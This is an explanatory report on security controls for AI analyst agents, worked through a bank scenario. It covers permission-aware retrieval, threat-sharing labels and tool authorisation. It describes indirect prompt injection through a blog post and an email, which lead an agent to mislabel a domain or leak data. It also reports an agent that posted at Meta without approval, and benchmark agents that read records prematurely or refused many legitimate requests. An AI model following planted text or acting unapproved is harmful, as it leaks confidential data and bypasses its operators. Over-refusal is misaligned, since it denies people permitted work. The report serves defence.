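# Policy and safety controls for AI analyst tools: source permissions, data sensitivity, prompt injection and tool authorisation

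## What an AI analyst tool does and how it can be misused

An AI analyst tool is a language model with search and other tools that helps a security analyst investigate and report. It reads threat reports, system logs and internal records, and writes assessments from them. In some deployments it also sends messages or blocks network traffic. Much of the material it reads is confidential, and attackers wrote some of it. Organisations therefore use controls, which are rules and software that limit what the tool may read, where the data may go and which actions it may take, and that record what it did.

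Many security analysts work in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for signs of intrusion. Detection software raises alerts all day, most of them harmless, and an analyst has to work out which ones are real. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. The analyst looks up the reputation of an outside address, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, identifies the device and finds its owner. Each query uses the result of the one before, so the analyst spends much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of it judging whether alerts are real.

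Other analysts study the attackers. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Microsoft does this. The team sorts incoming articles by priority, searches the web, commercial feeds and private databases for more on each incident, and drafts a report. One incident typically takes several hours.

Analysts already use language models for parts of this work. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a field study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% were about what commands meant and 22% were about writing or editing text. Banstola and colleagues built a tool that runs the whole chain of lookups and drafts the report. Across 108 alerts, analysts reused some or all of its text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The analysts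 chose which alerts to give it, so these figures do not describe the whole alert queue.

Practitioners make a similar distinction. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations. Most valued language models for reports and summaries, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as incident analysis. Their main fear was that an attack would be missed once people relied on the tool.

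### A request at a bank

For example, an analyst at a bank might receive an alert that points to a known criminal group. In one request, the analyst asks the AI tool to summarise what the bank can find on the group, check the suspicious domain the group uses, block the domain if it is malicious, and post a message to the incident channel, where the bank's responders coordinate. Four sources are relevant to the request.

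- A public blog post describes the group. Its text contains a hidden instruction to call the domain safe and send the summary to an address outside the bank.
- An industry report carries the labels TLP:AMBER+STRICT and PAP:AMBER. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) states how far a recipient may share threat information. The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) states what a recipient may do with it, given the risk that the attacker notices. Only this report names the domain.
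- The bank's internal logs record which of its machines connected to which outside addresses.
- A note with the label TLP:RED also discusses the group. Its author addressed it to two people, and the analyst is not one of them.

The tool has five functions. `search_reports` finds documents, `query_logs` searches the logs, and `lookup_domain` queries an outside service for a domain's reputation and network address. `send_message` delivers text to a named recipient, and `block_domain` makes the bank's network block traffic to a domain.

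### The agent loop

The bank's tool is an agent, a language model run in a loop in which it requests tool calls, reads the results and decides what to do next. The model cannot run anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model outputs a structured request with a function's name and arguments, and other software runs the function and returns the result. For the bank's request, the loop goes as follows.

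1. **Request.** The software around the model combines the bank's standing instructions, the descriptions of the five functions and the analyst's request, and passes them to the model.
2. **Retrieval.** The model asks for `search_reports` with the group's name. The software runs the search and gets back the blog post, the industry report and, if the search account has access to it, the TLP:RED note.
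3. **Context.** The software adds the documents to the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. The hidden instruction comes in with the blog post.
4. **Tool call.** The model finds the domain in the industry report and asks for `lookup_domain` with that name as the argument.
5. **Result.** The software runs the lookup and adds the reply to the context. The model can now ask for `query_logs` to find machines that contacted the domain's network address, and then for a block or a message. Steps 4 and 5 repeat for each call.
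6. **Answer.** When the model returns ordinary text with no further tool call, the loop ends and the analyst reads the result.

Ordinary code can inspect a model's function call and refuse it before the software executes it. In Banstola and colleagues' system, the model could call only a fixed set of read-only functions and the software validated the arguments, so a run that went wrong wasted an investigation but changed nothing. The bank's tool can do more damage because it can also send and block.

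Some products remove that checkpoint. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search, on its own servers, and several searches may finish before the customer's software receives a response. Customers can decide in advance whether to enable such a tool, but their own code does not run between searches.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from documents

A language model processes its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That sequence contains the bank's instructions, the analyst's request, the blog post and the descriptions of the functions. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the company's system inserts the function descriptions into the system message, the text that carries the developer's instructions.

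In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, to change what the model says or does. The attacker needs no access to the tool. In direct injection, the user types the hostile text.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a web form and a badly written program passes them on as part of its own query. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database engine can never run that text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models lack this separation. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, and there may never be a complete fix.

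Developers mark the boundaries between parts of the context with tags for each part's role, such as user or tool output, and train models to treat tool output as information without authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped the same passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from that activity. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then placed real user messages inside tool tags and applied the classifier. Across four models, it still gave a probability of 76–88% that the text came from a user, which showed that the style of the messages had outweighed the tags.

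The effect also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, 2% succeeded when the planted command registered most weakly as user text, and 70% when it registered most strongly.

Ye and colleagues examined models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest systems. Models also resist many attacks. In a separate test by the same researchers, all but one model ignored a plain planted command at least 98% of the time. The researchers attribute this to training on familiar attacks, which leaves a model exposed to unfamiliar wording. Tags and written warnings are still worth using, but they "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

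### The confused deputy

How much a planted instruction can achieve depends on the permissions of the program that follows it. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its permissions on their behalf. Hardy introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy* with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler that could write debugging output to a file they chose. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and where Tymshare stored its billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

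The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler held authority from both the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A customer who could not write to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

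Hardy's problem can arise at the bank without any attacker. Suppose the tool searches through one service account that can read every report. When the analyst asks about the group, the search returns the TLP:RED note and the summary includes its contents. The blog post adds to the risk because its author, who has no account at the bank, can try to make the tool send messages.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, gives an example. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and grants it broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity.

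That guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which rules out a tool that reads restricted reports and blocks domains. Many organisations will build one anyway. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed were very willing to adopt language models and said competitive pressure left them little choice.

David C regards a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could repair Tymshare's compiler by making it declare whose authority it was using, but nobody can rely on a model to keep its sources apart. A designer should therefore assume that an attacker whose text reaches the model could use its tools directly. The article repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under that rule,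 the bank's tool would lose `send_message` and `block_domain` as soon as it read the blog post. It then couldn't follow the hidden instruction to send the summary, but it also couldn't finish the analyst's job.

### Three harms and the controls that bear on them

**Disclosure** means that data reaches someone not entitled to it. Examples are sending data to the outside address in the hidden instruction and giving the analyst the TLP:RED note. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes three capabilities that together make theft of private data much more likely: access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The bank's tool has all three. It can send data out through `send_message` and also through `lookup_domain`, which passes the name of a domain from a restricted report to an outside service.

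**A false verdict** means the tool calls a malicious domain safe, or a safe one malicious. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) produced such verdicts by planting text in log fields, even though their model had no tools. Missing knowledge can also mislead a tool. At the university, Banstola and colleagues' tool was uncertain about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from one detection rule, for a kind of network tunnel that students often set up. The analysts knew students did this, but that information wasn't in any database the tool could query.

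**An unauthorised action** is a tool call that the analyst did not ask for or has no right to order. Sending the summary outside the bank is both an unauthorised action and a disclosure. A different planted instruction might make the tool block a domain that the bank needs for payments. Even when the verdict on a domain is correct, blocking it may not be allowed, because PAP:AMBER restricts steps that the attacker could notice.

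| Control | Disclosure | False verdict | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source permissions | Keep the TLP:RED note out of the analyst's results | Can exclude unreliable sources, at the cost of coverage | Reduce exposure to planted instructions |
| TLP and PAP labels | Set limits on who may receive the data | Little effect | Set limits on lookups and blocks |
| Prompts, filters and model training | Make a planted request to send data less likely to work | Make a planted verdict less likely to work | Make a planted tool call less likely to work |
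| Information-flow control | Stops labelled data from going to the wrong recipient | Shows that a verdict draws on untrusted text | Stops untrusted text from triggering an action |
| Tool-call authorisation | Refuses recipients outside the rules | Little effect on what the model writes | Refuses calls outside the rules |
| Human approval | Gives a person the chance to stop a message | Gives a person the chance to check the evidence | Gives a person the chance to stop the call |
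| Audit records | Help to trace a leak | Help to trace the sources of an error | Help to trace the cause of a call |

Prompts, filters and training are probabilistic safeguards and can fail against a new attack. Permissions and authorisation can be enforced by a policy engine, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses requests using fixed rules that planted text cannot override.

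Fixed rules offer the least protection against wrong verdicts. An opinion piece from the technology publisher O'Reilly explains that code can compare a payment with a limit but cannot make judgements such as whether an email is phishing. If the planted claim leads the bank's tool to classify the domain as safe, the tool never requests a block, so the policy engine has no call to check. The piece recommends keeping the consequences of such judgements reversible and having a person review the serious ones.

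That person needs evidence that the model did not write. Analysts at the university at first refused to rely on the tool's text accounts of its lookups, even when the accounts were correct. Banstola and colleagues then had the software attach a screenshot of each lookup page to the draft, and use of the tool rose sharply. At the bank, a screenshot from the reputation service could show the analyst that the service had flagged the domain described as safe in the summary.

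## Controlling which sources the tool may read

An access control list records which people or programs may read or change an item. At the bank, the list for the TLP:RED note contains two people, so any other analyst who tries to open the file gets an error. But the AI tool can still give that analyst the note's contents if its search ignores the list. Permission-aware retrieval prevents this by applying the lists to every search the tool runs.

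The lists need separate enforcement because similarity search doesn't check them. In the usual procedure, described in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), software cuts documents into passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and adds the best few to the model's context. A question about the criminal group will match the TLP:RED note as readily as the public blog post, whoever asks it.

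### From login to context

A permission-aware search at the bank has four steps.

1. The software establishes who is asking. It takes the analyst's identity from the bank's login system and never from the conversation, where anyone can type that they are the head of incident response.
2. It looks up that person's current roles and group memberships in the staff directory.
3. It searches only the passages that those roles and groups may read.
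4. It checks each selected passage again with the system that holds the original, just before the text enters the context, and drops any that the analyst may no longer read.

If the software cannot complete a step, it should return less information. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) applies this rule to an assistant that remembers conversations with many people. When the software cannot identify who is present, it gives the model only public items.

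Logs need different checks because `query_logs` returns database rows, and a single query can combine many records. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, recommends that software outside the model check three things before a query runs: whether the user may see the particular customer or machine, whether the user's role covers that data source, and which fields to mask. Ahmed compared two agents on 21 synthetic questions. The agent that turned questions straight into queries committed seven policy violations, and the agent with the checks committed none. When both chose to answer, they were right equally often. The test is very small, but it suggests that the checks did not make permitted answers less accurate.

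### The analyst's identity or a shared account

The tool can search under the analyst's own identity by presenting each source system with a short-lived credential issued for that analyst. The document store then applies its own access control list, as if the analyst had opened the file directly. Even if the tool's code has a bug, the store does not send a TLP:RED note that the analyst is not permitted to read. However, the tool has to query every system separately, which is slow, and some older systems do not accept such credentials.

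A shared service account is faster because it reads everything in advance and builds a single index that all analysts share. But the tool's own code must then enforce every restriction, and wherever it omits one, the account's broad rights apply. Like Tymshare's compiler, the tool has authority that the person asking lacks.

The bank can combine the two by using the shared index to find candidate passages, then fetching the text of each one under the analyst's identity. With this approach, a mistake in the tool's filter no longer delivers a restricted file to the model. The shared index remains sensitive, since it holds vectors and often text from every document.

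Neither arrangement corrects a list that was already wrong. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, cite 2024 news that customers of Microsoft's Copilot had found it could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. A file that everyone has permission to open can go unnoticed for years until a search tool includes it in an answer.

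### Filtering before or after the similarity search

Suppose an analyst may read 10% of the bank's passages, and that permission is unrelated to relevance. If the software finds the ten closest passages and then removes the forbidden ones, one remains on average. In about 35% of searches (0.9¹⁰), all ten are forbidden, so the analyst gets nothing and may conclude that the bank holds nothing relevant.

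Fetching more passages reduces the problem.

| Passages fetched before filtering | Readable passages, on average | Searches with none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 35% |
| 20 | 2 | 12% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.003% |

Permission and relevance are rarely independent in practice. Analysts will do better than these figures when they ask about their own team's cases and worse when they ask about a group whose reports are mostly restricted.

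Filtering by permission before the search fills every place in the results with a passage the user may read, as long as enough exist. Liu measured the effect on 10,000 simulated histories of group conversations. A search that ignored permissions put forbidden items into 82% of contexts. When the software checked permissions before ranking, none of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden item. The share of relevant permitted items among the top five results was also 30 percentage points higher, because forbidden items no longer took up places.

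Late filtering also sends restricted text through more of the system. If a second model re-ranks the results before the permission check, that model has already processed the TLP:RED note. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems. In one of them, fetching first and checking afterwards exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of basic queries. In another, leakage between customers' data fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries after the check moved into the database through row-level security, which returns only the rows an account may read.

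Early filtering can make a search miss passages the analyst is allowed to read. In a large index, the search software follows links between neighbouring vectors towards the closest match instead of comparing the question with every vector. If the filter excludes most vectors, the search can end before it reaches the permitted ones. When the analyst is allowed to read only a small set of passages, the software can avoid this by comparing the question with all of them.

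### Stale lists, shared answers and linked records

A shared index usually holds copies of the access control lists, which go out of date. If the bank refreshes them each night, an analyst who leaves the fraud team at nine in the morning can still search the team's files until the next refresh. The check against the original list in step 4 prevents this. It has to run again for every call to the model, including retries, because the analyst may have lost access since the previous call.

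Some indexes hide a deleted passage but keep its vector until an administrator rebuilds the index. A survey by Liu and colleagues describes research in which an attacker with access to the stored vectors could partly reconstruct the deleted text. It also covers a system that combined document search with a graph of linked records. That system's defences remained vulnerable when 5–10% of the documents' labels were wrong.

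Cached answers can also bypass the lists. To save time, a tool may store an answer and reuse it when someone repeats the question. If a recipient of the TLP:RED note asks about the criminal group and the analyst later asks the same question, the cached answer discloses the note's contents to the analyst without any new search. The software should therefore reuse an answer only after checking that the new user may read every source behind it.

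Long-term memory needs the same check, but summaries make it harder to apply. Liu labels each remembered item with the set of people who may see it. Only people who appear in every item's set may see a summary that combines several items. If the tool summarises the TLP:RED note together with the industry report, only people entitled to both documents may read the summary. If the software cannot trace a summary's sources, it does not store the summary for reuse.

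Knowledge graphs, which store people, domains and incidents as points joined by links, need a permission check at each link. A search might start at the public blog post, follow a link to the criminal group, then another to the TLP:RED note. A check on the starting document alone would miss the link to the note. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Retrieval Pivot that checks authorisation at every step through the graph.

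### Every participant must be entitled

So far, the person who asked the question has also been the one who read the answer. The bank's analyst also wants the tool to post in the incident channel, where many people will read the message. Bhatt and colleagues propose that in such cases every participant must be entitled to whatever the software retrieves. Participants include everyone copied in on an email and everyone who can read a shared document.

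An example shows why checking the access rights of the person asking is not enough. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message. It tells Alice's assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant finds $7 million in her files, which she is entitled to read, and suggests 7 May. The reply looks ordinary, so Alice sends it, and Bob learns the revenue.

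A filter that scans the reply for confidential figures would probably let a date through. The participant rule stops the leak earlier, because the software keeps the revenue document out of the context if Bob is not allowed to read it. When Alice reviews each draft herself, Bhatt and colleagues would also let her consent to using the document. An assistant that sends mail without review should always exclude it.

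The rule can make a tool much less useful, because each person who joins a conversation can only shrink the set of documents that everyone may read. If an outside contractor in the bank's incident channel may not see the industry report, the message cannot draw on that report, which is the only source that names the domain. The tool also has to write the message in a fresh context, since the analyst's existing context contains the report. The responders who need to know the domain will have to get it another way, for example in a channel without the contractor.

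The same rule covers fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on an organisation's own files. A fine-tuned model can reproduce or paraphrase its training material for anyone who uses it, and access control lists don't apply to facts stored in its parameters. Bhatt and colleagues would therefore limit access to the model to people who may read every document used to train it.

If a bank trained a model on all its files, it might find that nobody was allowed to read them all, and so nobody could use the model. The bank would instead have to choose a group of people and a set of documents such that everyone in the group may read every document in the set. Finding the largest such combination is computationally hard. As a shortcut, Bhatt and colleagues take each distinct access control list as a candidate group, collect all the documents that group may read, then add anyone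 else who may read all of them. Microsoft built its first version of this method into Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company data. For the bank's restricted threat reports, retrieval works better than training, because an administrator can withdraw a document from a search far more easily than from a trained model.

### Letting a language model make the decision

Access control lists take work to maintain, and some developers would prefer to describe roles in ordinary language and have a language model apply them. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *ARBITER*. A model compares each question with the user's role before the search and checks the finished answer against the role.

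The researchers had no public set of company documents with known permissions, so they used the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, in which each class of character can cast only certain spells. The 603 spell descriptions stood in for documents and the character classes for job roles. The system should have refused 261 of the 389 test questions and answered the other 128. With the best of four models, it made the right decision 85% of the time and had an F1 score of 89%. F1 combines precision (the share of refusals that were correct) and recall (the share of forbidden questions that the system refused). A simple filter that matched the user's class against each spell's tags reached 91% accuracy and 93% F1 with the same model.

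Precision was 87% and recall 91%, so ARBITER let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions and refused about 35 of the 128 permitted ones. The simple filter let through about five forbidden questions. Lorenzo and colleagues attribute the simple filter's errors partly to the similarity search and partly to the model, which sometimes answered using information about the game from its training. A model would not be able to do this with a confidential note unless someone had trained it on the note.

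A 9% error rate on forbidden questions is a serious weakness in an access decision because the user can rephrase and try again. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, a user who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 61% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who learns from each refusal could succeed more often. The paper warns that the method may not be adequate for classified documents or highly regulated financial settings, which would include the bank.

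The ARBITER models were small and are now old, but current models have trouble with access decisions too. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave agents broader access than the people making requests. Each of the 100 tasks had two versions with different records, so that the requester was entitled to what they asked for in one version but not the other. To pass a pair, an agent had to complete the permitted version and do no harm in the forbidden one. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs.

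Most violations (78.3%) were premature reads, which happened before the agent reached a decision. In one example, an agent handling a payment opens the recipient's confidential bank details while it is still finding out whether anyone has verified the recipient. It then correctly refuses to pay, but it has already read the record. Only 9.3% of violations were wrong decisions made after sufficient checking. Two configurations of GPT 6.2 seldom read too early but refused 32–45% of legitimate requests.

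On 12 tasks that required a check before reading a record, Zhao and Lin told four models which checks to make, but not the results. Success rates had ranged from 31% to 86%, and rose to at least 97% for every model. This is a good reason to put the checks in the tool's instructions. But someone has to identify the right checks in advance, and ordinary code can often then enforce them. Zhao and Lin treat the model's judgement as an addition to technical enforcement.

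*Privacy Conductor* (2026) uses a gate with fixed rules, rather than the model, to control access to documents. The gate permits or denies each document before the model receives it, based on the user's role and relationship to the data. It never reads the text of the request, so rephrasing a question does not affect which documents it permits.

### The exposure at Meta

In March 2026, an AI agent's advice led to a data exposure inside Meta. An engineer had asked the in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Jyoti Mann reported the incident in The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026), using internal communications and an incident report, and Meta confirmed it.

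A second employee followed the advice, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). For nearly two hours, employees without authorisation could reach systems that held sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said that nobody had misused user data and that the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

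Permission-aware retrieval would probably not have prevented this incident. The published accounts describe bad advice and an employee who acted on it, neither of which required the agent to read a forbidden document. Whether the agent may post is a question of tool authorisation. The incident still matters for retrieval because every check in this section relies on the underlying permissions. If the second employee's change loosened those permissions, a search tool that applied them correctly would have served the exposed data to anyone who asked. Copies in a cache or the tool's memory could also have remained available after Meta restored the restrictions.

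### The TLP:RED note

When the bank's analyst asks about the criminal group, the software identifies the analyst from the login and looks up the analyst's groups. Those groups may read the blog post and the industry report. The access control list for the TLP:RED note contains only its two recipients, so the software excludes the note before comparing any vectors. It then rechecks the two remaining documents, and both enter the context. The blog post's hidden instruction enters with it, because the analyst is allowed to read the post.

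This result depends on each document's access list matching its label. TLP:RED restricts the note to named recipients, but if one of them saves a copy in a folder the whole team can open, the copy may inherit the folder's access list. The search would then return the note to the analyst without breaking any of its rules. When the bank's software adds a document to the index, it should set the access list from the label, and leave the document out if it cannot.

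The bank also has to decide what to tell the analyst about withheld sources. Ahmed suggests that when a user may see only some of the relevant data, the tool can return that part and explain the limit. But a message that the tool had withheld one document about this group would reveal that the document exists, which may itself be sensitive. The bank could instead print the same line on every report, stating that the search covered only sources the analyst may read.

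### Testing the filter with marker documents

The bank can test these controls by planting marker documents in its own system. These are invented files with content that appears nowhere else. Data owners already use similar files, under names such as canaries and sentinel documents, to find out whether someone else's system has indexed their collection.

A marker for the TLP:RED filter could be a false note stating that the criminal group uses a made-up program called Heronlatch. The tester gives two test accounts access to the note, then asks about Heronlatch from a third. The software should place no passage from the note in the third account's context. The tester then asks from one of the permitted accounts, where the passage should appear. This second check is needed because the passage might be missing from the third account's context only because the software never indexed the file.

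The tester should inspect the context as well as the answer, because a model can read a forbidden passage and leave it out of its reply. Searching answers for the marker's exact words is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed copied phrases from a model's answers. The filter eliminated copied runs of 20 tokens, but an attacker using three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

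The same marker can test the other failures.

| Possible failure | Test |
|---|---|
| Stale access list | Remove an account's access, then ask about the marker immediately |
| Shared cache or memory | Ask from a permitted account, then repeat the question from a forbidden one |
| Linked records | Link a public document to the marker, then ask about the public document from a forbidden account |
| Several participants | Ask from a permitted account in a channel that includes a forbidden one |
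| Incomplete deletion | Delete the marker, then ask about it from an account that had access |

The number of queries matters because some leaks are rare. In the database study, the leak rate before row-level security was 0.2%. At that rate, a test of 100 independent queries would find no leaks about 82% of the time, and the tester would need about 1,500 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Software can run that many overnight. The bank should repeat the test whenever it changes the index, the staff directory or the search code.

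## Labelling sensitive data and limiting where it may go

When a file that the analyst may read is in the model's context, the bank must also decide whether the tool may send the file's text to another company, quote it in a message or act on it. Organisations that supply threat information usually set these limits with labels.

### Who may receive the information

The *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), defines four labels and a stricter form of one of them. The current version, 2.0, dates from 2022.

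| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only; in a meeting, the people present |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Members of the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | Members of the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone, subject to copyright |

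"Clients" are people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient. Customers who only hold an account at the bank are not clients in this sense, so the bank may not send them a TLP:AMBER report.

A source can add restrictions, and a recipient who wants to share more widely needs the source's explicit permission. For example, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2* from CIRCL, a Luxembourg incident response centre, includes an extra tag that forbids recipients from revealing where the information came from. A tool that summarises a document with this tag must leave out the source's name.

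TLP is not legally binding and does not override legal obligations, according to the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). FIRST did not design TLP to set rules for encryption or handling, and leaves its use in automated exchanges to the designers of each system. The label on the industry report therefore limits who may receive it, but does not cover how the bank may use the domain in the report.

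### What the recipient may do with it

The PAP covers how information may be used. According to ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, it first appeared in 2016 in MISP, a platform for sharing threat information. Some defensive steps reveal to attackers that they have been noticed, and the attackers may then change their methods or hide. *STIX 2.1 PAP marking definition* (Kamienski, 2022) describes PAP as a statement of how much of that risk is acceptable.

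Kamienski's specification lists the levels but does not define what each one permits. The general rules in the table below follow ANSSI's interpretation of the levels, as summarised in OpenClassrooms' *Comply With Protocols for Using and Disseminating Information*. The other columns come from ANSSI's *Frequently asked questions*, which covers information the agency itself produces. Interpretations may differ in other sources.

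| Level | General rule | Search public databases | Submit to an online analysis service that may share results | Block traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP:RED | Use only on systems dedicated to investigation and detection | No | No | No |
| PAP:AMBER | Passive use that the attacker cannot see | Yes | No | No |
| PAP:GREEN | Non-intrusive contact with malicious systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PAP:CLEAR | No limits beyond law and licences | Yes | Yes | Yes |

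A document can have a wide audience and narrow permitted uses, or the reverse. Under ANSSI's rules, any member of the community may use information labelled TLP:GREEN and PAP:AMBER to hunt for an attacker on its own network, but nobody may use it to block traffic. Information labelled TLP:AMBER and PAP:GREEN has fewer permitted readers, but they may use it to block traffic.

The bank's industry report is TLP:AMBER+STRICT and PAP:AMBER. The analyst may read it and search the logs for the domain. If the bank follows ANSSI's reading, the analyst may not use `block_domain` unless the source agrees, even when the domain is plainly malicious.

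`lookup_domain` is harder to judge. ANSSI permits searches of public databases at PAP:AMBER but warns that some services share their customers' searches with third parties. If the attacker runs the domain's name server, a fresh request for the domain's network address could also reach the attacker. The lookup also gives an outside company a domain name that TLP:AMBER+STRICT restricts to the bank. Searching an offline copy of a public database avoids all three problems, and ANSSI permits it even at PAP:RED.

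Lookups can also happen by accident. In a feature request on GitHub, a MISP user asked that hovering over a PAP:RED item never trigger an automatic lookup, and that each lookup module show whether its source is internal or external. The bank's software needs the same information about its own functions.

### How labels travel with the data

Organisations exchange much of their threat information in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format from the industry body OASIS. A STIX file represents each threat actor, indicator or other item as a separate object with named fields. Labels, called marking definitions, are also objects, each with its own identifier. An indicator for a malicious address can list the identifiers of several markings. In OASIS's *using marking definitions*, for example, one indicator refers to both TLP:AMBER and a copyright statement.

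Authors can also mark single fields. *Granular Markings*, a page of the STIX 2.0 specification, gives the example of an indicator whose name is TLP:GREEN, description TLP:AMBER and detection pattern TLP:RED. Links between objects need labels as well. OASIS's *using granular markings* describes a fictional organisation that labels the link between an indicator and a TLP:RED threat actor as TLP:RED. At the bank, the fact that a domain belongs to a particular criminal group may be more sensitive than either name alone.

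STIX 2.1 came out before TLP 2.0 and has no built-in marking for TLP:AMBER+STRICT. CISA asked MITRE to devise one, and the result was OASIS's *Proposed STIX extension for TLP 2.0*. PAP also needs an extension. Kamienski's specification gives every PAP marking a fixed identifier and forbids creating others, so a policy engine can compare identifiers instead of interpreting text.

Software that does not support an extension may import an object without its restriction. Some products also ignore markings on single fields. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Data Markings* reports that the company's threat intelligence platform does this. In such a product, a TLP:RED field could be handled under the looser label of the object around it. The bank should test its import software with objects that rely on extensions and objects with marked fields, and hold back any object whose marking the software cannot interpret.

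### Missing labels and mixed documents

A document's TLP label belongs in the header and footer of each page. A passage in the search index can easily lose that header, so the retrieval software should copy the label into the metadata of every passage. It should read the label's words and not rely on the colour, because Belgium's cybersecurity agency (CCB) sometimes departs from FIRST's colours for practical reasons (CCB, *Traffic Light Protocol TLP v2.5*, 2025).

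When only part of a document is sensitive, CIRCL tells authors to label each line. The software can then label each passage separately. If a passage contains both TLP:GREEN and TLP:AMBER text, both sets of restrictions should apply to the whole passage.

Published practice conflicts on how to treat a document with no label. CISA tells people in a conversation to assume TLP:CLEAR when the speaker gives no label. That is a poor rule for a bank's files, where a missing label often means that somebody forgot it or a conversion removed it. The US government's scheme for sensitive unclassified information treats a missing marking as something to resolve. Notice 2026-07 from the US Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) requires agencies to have a process for challenges over improper or absent markings.

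The bank could keep every unlabelled file inside the organisation, under its existing access control list, until the owner assigns a label. It can treat the blog post as public because the software fetched it from a public website. For chat, CISA suggests pinning a message that sets a default TLP level for the channel.

A document may also have a TLP label but no PAP label. When ANSSI receives such a document from another organisation, it applies FIRST's TLP definitions, which don't limit defensive actions. It encourages its partners to add a PAP label. Before blocking a domain listed in such a document, the bank can ask the source whether to avoid alerting the attacker.

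### Does sending text to a model provider count as sharing?

If another company hosts the model, the bank's software sends that company the whole context at every step of the agent loop, so the industry report would leave the bank several times in one investigation. FIRST's standard does not mention model providers, so the bank has to decide whether sending the report to one counts as disclosure to a third party.

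The argument that sending information to the provider is not sharing treats the provider as part of the bank's own equipment. Banks already keep confidential email and files on other companies' servers, and in normal operation the provider's employees do not read them. ANSSI's rules give this view some support. They allow recipients to store ANSSI's information unencrypted on public cloud services dedicated to investigation or detection, if the service stays isolated when an attacker compromises the monitored systems. For real-time detection using information marked TLP:AMBER and PAP:AMBER, the customer needs an agreement that gives it exclusive control of its data. ANSSI also lets contractors receive TLP:AMBER information solely to protect the organisation that hired them, but only contractors embedded in that organisation may receive TLP:RED information.

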